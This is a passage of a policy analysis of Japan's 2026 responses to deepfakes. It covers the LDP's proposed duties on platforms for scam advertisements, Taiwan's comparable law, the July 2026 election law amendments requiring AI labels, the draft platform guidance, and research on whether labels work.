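OP lets the government act against false information without officials having to judge speech, such as whether a video is deceptive. Publishers decide whether to sign their content, and readers decide whom to believe. This avoids endangering free expression, a concern that also led the Information Distribution Platform Act to leave deletion decisions to companies. The government can fund the technology without a new law or regulator, and Japanese companies might be able to export it.

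It also helps with the polling-station hoax, which the Act's deletion procedure may not cover. An election office can sign the genuine notice so that a voter who has doubts can check it within seconds. Tottori's plan to sign public announcements is a step towards this.

A voluntary scheme leaves the work to publishers who are already honest and readers who are already careful, while people who make deepfakes can ignore it without penalty. Platforms are best placed to change this because they could show signatures to everyone by default, but subsidies for Japanese publishers give platforms little reason to do so.

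## From voluntary action to legal duties: scam advertisements and elections

In 2026, LDP politicians turned to laws that would put direct pressure on platforms. In May, a party project team called for duties and penalties to stop deepfake scam advertisements. In July, the Diet passed a cross-party law on false information in elections, with much weaker enforcement than the team had proposed for scam advertisements.

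### The case against scam advertisements

In a typical social media investment scam, a fraudster wins someone's trust without ever meeting them and then takes their money for an investment that does not exist. Some victims first see an advertisement in which a deepfake of a famous person recommends the scheme. The LDP's joint project team on deepfakes cited police figures for 2025 in *ディープフェイク詐欺広告対策に関する提言* ("Proposal on measures against deepfake scam advertisements"), dated 19 May 2026. The police recorded 9,538 such scams and losses of ¥127.47 billion, both up by about half on the year before. The average loss was about ¥13.4 million.

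The team belonged to the LDP's Policy Research Council. Its proposal lists no members and mentions neither Hirai nor the AI team. Masaaki Taira hosts the text on his website, but he may not have helped write it. The proposal is therefore evidence of how opinion in the party was moving, but offers little evidence of Hirai's own views.

The LDP had already tried asking platforms to act voluntarily. In May 2024 its working team on fake celebrity advertisements called for an urgent request to platforms and for ministries to work together. According to the 2026 team, this helped for a while, but the effect faded and losses rose again. Generative AI had also made the fakes so convincing that ordinary users could no longer tell them from real videos. One fraudulent advertisement seemed to show Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi promoting an investment on the government's behalf. The team therefore did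 not think media literacy alone could solve the problem.

The team also doubted that platforms wanted to solve the problem. It cited a 2025 Reuters investigation that put Meta's income from fraudulent advertising at about 10% of its 2024 revenue, or $16 billion. The team argued that, if this was true, platforms had a financial reason to put revenue ahead of protecting users, and voluntary efforts had clear limits.

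### The four duties

The team asked the government to consider a law with four parts:

- a clear definition of the advertisements it bans, with information for consumers about who commissioned and paid for an advertisement, and a label if AI made it;
- a duty on platforms to check advertisers' identities before running their advertisements;
- a duty to delete a scam advertisement promptly after a ministry with the legal power to do so reports it;
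- orders and penalties for platforms that fail to comply.

The definition has to come first because Japan's consumer law assumes that a real business is selling a real product. The law is poorly suited to anonymous groups abroad that advertise nonexistent investments.

Identity checks would be fairly easy for advertisers in Japan, who could use the chip in their national ID card. But the team acknowledged that most scam advertisers are overseas, and it put off deciding how to check them.

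The deletion duty is the sharpest break with earlier policy. Companies decide what to delete under the Information Distribution Platform Act of 2024, whereas under this duty a ministry would identify the advertisement and the platform would have to delete it. Such a duty is easier to defend for fraud than for politics, because officials can ask a celebrity whether they endorsed an investment without taking a side in an election.

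The team was interested in penalizing platforms that ignore their duty by making them jointly liable for victims' losses. This could matter more than a fine, because the cost to the platform would grow with the harm. The team left open which ministry would be in charge and what form the law would take, and wanted the rules to respect freedom of expression.

It also called for two measures to start without waiting for a law. One was a public website for reporting fake celebrity advertisements. The other was a set of voluntary guidelines, as a stopgap, under which platforms would publish how many reports they received, how many advertisements they deleted and how long they took.

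### What happened in Taiwan

The team's main evidence came from Taiwan, whose legislature passed an anti-fraud law in July 2024. Platforms there must verify advertisers, show who is behind an advertisement and whether AI made it, and act within 24 hours of learning of a scam advertisement. A breach can cost up to NT$100 million, about ¥460 million, and the authorities can restrict or block a platform's traffic. A platform that fails to act shares liability for the victim's losses, while one that responds in good faith has legal protection.

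Taiwanese officials told the team that reports of scam advertisements fell from about 6,000 a week to tens or hundreds after the identity checks began in May 2025, and stayed low. A fall this large is persuasive evidence that the checks worked, particularly because Taiwan also had an official reporting website, Fraud Buster, which should have made reporting easier. Fraud Buster also uses AI to look for suspicious advertisements. In some cases, the authorities send a deletion notice within an hour.

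This makes it hard to separate the effect of the law from that of the website, and the team thought both were important. The figures also count reported advertisements, not money lost. Fraudsters in Taiwan moved towards ordinary user posts and single-page websites, so losses may have fallen much less than the reports did.

Japan would have the same problem from the start. Only about 40% of its social media investment frauds began with an advertisement, and the rest began elsewhere, for example through direct messages or dating apps. Even a law that removed every scam advertisement would not change how most cases begin. The team knew this and asked for a permanent body to coordinate ministries and keep up with new methods.

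### Penalties under the AI law

A month before the scam proposal, the AI/web3 Subcommittee of the digital headquarters published the Liberal Democratic Party of Japan's *AI White Paper 2.0* (2026). Its English overview does not mention deepfakes, elections or Hirai by name. None of the meetings it lists was about disinformation, whereas the AI team held two on the subject before its 2024 paper.

The subcommittee's general view of regulation had shifted, though. It wanted to replace the argument over "more or less regulation" with one about "designing trust", using rules, technical checks and public literacy together. It wrote that waiting for a serious accident before legislating "must be fundamentally reconsidered". It asked for stronger enforcement of Article 16 of the AI Promotion Act, which covers investigations and guidance. It also asked for clearer rules on using people's voices without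 permission, which could help an actor or a politician whose voice someone has cloned.

According to UPI's *Japan ruling party seeks AI penalties over deepfakes, piracy* (2026), the subcommittee wanted the government to study penalties for businesses that ignore its requests for information under the AI law. The headline mentions deepfakes, but the article's examples are AI services that copy anime and manga characters.

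Such a penalty would fill a gap in the Act, since the government currently cannot force an uncooperative company to answer. But it would apply only to a failure to answer, so someone who posted a deepfake of a candidate would face no new risk, and neither would the AI company, provided it replied.

### The elections of 2025 and 2026

Elections gave the Diet a more urgent reason to act. Shinichi Yamaguchi (2026), who had briefed the AI team in 2023, wrote in the business magazine Toyo Keizai that foreign interference had become a realistic concern in the upper house election of July 2025. The article's headline referred to traces of foreign involvement, which are grounds for suspicion but do not prove that a foreign government ran a campaign or changed any votes.

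The AI fakes in the lower house election of February 2026 are better documented. J-CAST News described two in *選挙での中傷動画根絶は出来るか* (2026) ("Can smear videos in elections be stamped out?"). One showed elderly women who did not exist praising Takaichi in the street. It appeared on X the day after the official campaign began and had 1.84 million views within a week. The other showed the two leaders of the opposition Centrist Reform Alliance knocking over a desk during a party broadcast and starting to dance with fans. It had more than a million views in a day.

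The first video especially casts doubt on labels as a solution. The original carried a notice that AI had made it, but by 3 February that version had disappeared and a copy without the notice was circulating.

The chatbot Grok also wrongly identified a genuine video of a large rally crowd, posted by one candidate, as AI-generated, according to The Decoder's *Japan's lower house election becomes a testing ground for generative AI misinformation*. The same article cites a survey by Yamaguchi in which 51.5% of respondents believed fake news was true. That figure does not measure how many people believed the February videos or how many voted differently because of them.

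Hürriyet Daily News' *Japan tightens social media rules for elections* (2026) also mentions claims that people used AI content to smear candidates in the LDP's 2025 leadership contest. The party writing the rules therefore had its own reasons to want them, though it may also have had reasons not to look too closely at these claims.

### The July 2026 amendments

Six parties submitted the election bill on 24 June, Jiji Press reported in *Ruling, Opposition Parties Submit Bills on Social Media Use*. They were the LDP, its coalition partner the Japan Innovation Party, the Centrist Reform Alliance, the Democratic Party for the People, Sanseito and Team Mirai. The bill came from a cross-party council on election campaigning, and the LDP's Eikei Suzuki answered questions about it as one of its sponsors.

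A lower house committee approved the bill unanimously the next day, according to the Communist Party newspaper Shimbun Akahata's *選挙ＳＮＳ規制法案可決* (2026) ("Election social media bill approved"). The full lower house passed it on 26 June, which one news site wrongly reported as its enactment. The upper house gave it final approval on 13 July.

The law amends the Public Offices Election Act and the Information Distribution Platform Act. The communications ministry's outline lists three new duties.

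Anyone who distributes online campaign material containing AI-made or AI-altered images or video must display a notice saying so. The duty covers material that supports a candidate and, during the official campaign, material that opposes one. It does not apply to trivial edits or to pictures that nobody would mistake for real footage. The ministry's one-page summary gives illustrations and animation as examples of such pictures.

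Internet users must not damage the fairness of an election by publishing falsehoods or distorting facts about candidates, with or without AI.

The large platforms the minister has designated must take "necessary measures" to reduce the harm from illegal, false or distorted information that could make an election unfair. They choose measures that suit their service and publish an annual account of what they did. This duty is weaker than the ban on spreading false information that some foreign news reports described.

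The duties overlap only partly. Anyone who posted the copied video of the elderly women as campaign material would now have to label it, because the duty falls on distributors as well as makers. The clip of the dancing leaders is a harder case, since the poster could argue that it was a joke and not an attempt to stop anyone being elected. A fake sound recording of a candidate needs no label, but the duty not to spread falsehoods still applies.

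The false notice about a polling station, which the 2024 Act's deletion procedure did not cover, is also outside both of the users' duties if it is plain text and does not concern a candidate. Because it is false information that could damage the fairness of an election, platforms must have measures for dealing with the harm it causes, but they still do not have to delete it.

The same law also removes the old special limits on who may send campaign emails, which extends the opening up of online campaigning that Hirai wanted in 2012.

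All of the law's provisions on false information take effect on 1 March 2027. Their first large test will be the nationwide local elections on 11 and 25 April. Nihon Jiji Shimbun reported those dates in *統一地方選の期日特例法が成立* (2026) ("Law setting local election dates enacted").

### The draft guidance for platforms

The phrase "necessary measures" is vague, so the law requires the communications minister to issue guidance. The ministry published a draft on 23 October. It recommends action in nine areas, according to Kanehiro Akinai (2026) in *選挙の偽情報対策、大手SNSに推奨措置の指針案* ("Draft guidance recommends measures for large social networks against election disinformation"). These include more staff around elections, stronger action against automated posting, and a contact point for candidates. Platforms could also show which country a poster is in and display official election information prominently.

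The ministry recommended a simple tool for people to label the AI content they post. It also wanted platforms to look for harmful, unlabelled AI content and add warnings themselves. That would help with unlabelled copies if the detection worked. Grok's mistake about the rally is a reason for some caution, since a false warning could discredit a real video during a campaign.

Some platforms pay people according to how many views their posts attract. In the draft, the ministry also suggested setting stricter conditions for these payments or suspending them. The Communist member Taku Yamazoe had raised the issue in the upper house committee, Shimbun Akahata reported in *選挙ＳＮＳ規制へ* ("Towards regulating social media in elections", 2026). Suzuki had promised only that the parties would discuss it.

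In *生成AI時代の偽誤情報* ("False information in the age of generative AI"), slides for a panel in Miyagi prefecture, Yuya Shibuya (2026) of the University of Tokyo examined copied posts after the 2024 Noto earthquake and found that about 85% came from accounts whose owners probably did not speak Japanese. Many false or copied posts appeared to have been posted to get views, so cutting payments for views is a promising way to reduce them without judging each claim.

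All nine areas are suggestions, and each platform decides which to adopt. The ministry does not require platforms to delete individual posts, and the draft discourages deletion where a milder step would do. The draft gives no examples of harmful information, because the ministry feared that platforms would treat a list as an instruction to delete.

Public comments closed on 24 November. The ministry planned to consider them, finalise the text, and bring it into force with the law on 1 March.

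### Penalties and political truth

The two policies of 2026 look quite different side by side.

| | Scam-advertisement proposal, May 2026 | Election amendments, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Status | Party proposal | Enacted, in force from 1 March 2027 |
| AI labels | On advertisements | On realistic images and video in online campaign material |
| Deletion | Required after a report from an authorised ministry | Left to platforms |
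| Penalties | Orders, penalties and possible liability for losses | None for the new duties themselves, but fines can enforce annual reporting |

Critics focused on the last row. In an interview with Kazunori Kawamura (2026), a professor at Takushoku University who sits on a communications ministry study group, J-CAST News summed up the bill as having no penalties and leaving matters to companies. Kawamura thought enforcement would first need a standard for what counts as disinformation. Without one, a platform might treat a video of one politician as fake and leave up a similar video of another. Japanese and foreign companies would also probably disagree about which measures were "necessary".

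Kawamura suspected that the bill had been kept vague for political reasons. Opposition members were pressing Takaichi over allegations about smear videos, and a detailed debate could have drawn more attention to the allegations. With local elections approaching, the parties had to pass something.

The 2024 Act's orders and fines apply to a platform that fails to publish its annual report properly. But a platform could take weak measures, describe them accurately and pay no fine. Because the report is annual, outsiders may also not learn what a platform did during an election until long after the winner has taken office.

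In an interview with Toyo Keizai (2026), Yoshimasa Hayashi, then communications minister, defended the government's restraint. He argued that even when an obvious lie spreads during a campaign, the government cannot easily declare it false, because it must protect political activity and free expression. Japan's Home Ministry interfered in elections before the war, and Hayashi said such conduct would be unacceptable today.

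This is a strong argument against letting a minister decide which political claims are true, but a weaker one against penalties for leaving off an AI label, because a label shows whether software made a video, not whether its message is true. It also does not explain why a platform that does nothing should escape a fine. The News International's *Japan enacts new election law mandating AI labels on social media* (2026) cites another explanation from the Nikkei newspaper, that Tokyo may have wanted to avoid a dispute with Washington like the European Union's over fines on platforms.

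### Whether AI labels work

The label duty is based on the assumption that voters will treat a video differently if they know it is AI-made. In a 2025 study, Shibuya, Nakazato and Takagi examined how people judge the accuracy of video posts that carry an AI warning. According to Shibuya's slides, warnings have some effect, but it varies with the viewer's characteristics. People tend to rely more on their existing beliefs than on the warning.

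This modestly supports labels but gives reason not to expect much from them in a campaign. The voters most pleased by a fake video of a candidate they oppose may be the least affected by its label. Shibuya concluded that giving everyone the same warning is not enough, and recommended teaching people about manipulation before they encounter it, especially those most likely to be deceived.

The label's wording and position could also matter, but the law specifies neither. Experts raised this at a ministry study group. Akinai contrasts Japan with the US state of Utah, which prescribes the label's text and requires provenance data inside the file. Such data might have helped a platform restore the missing notice on the video of the elderly women, unless whoever copied the video had removed the data too.
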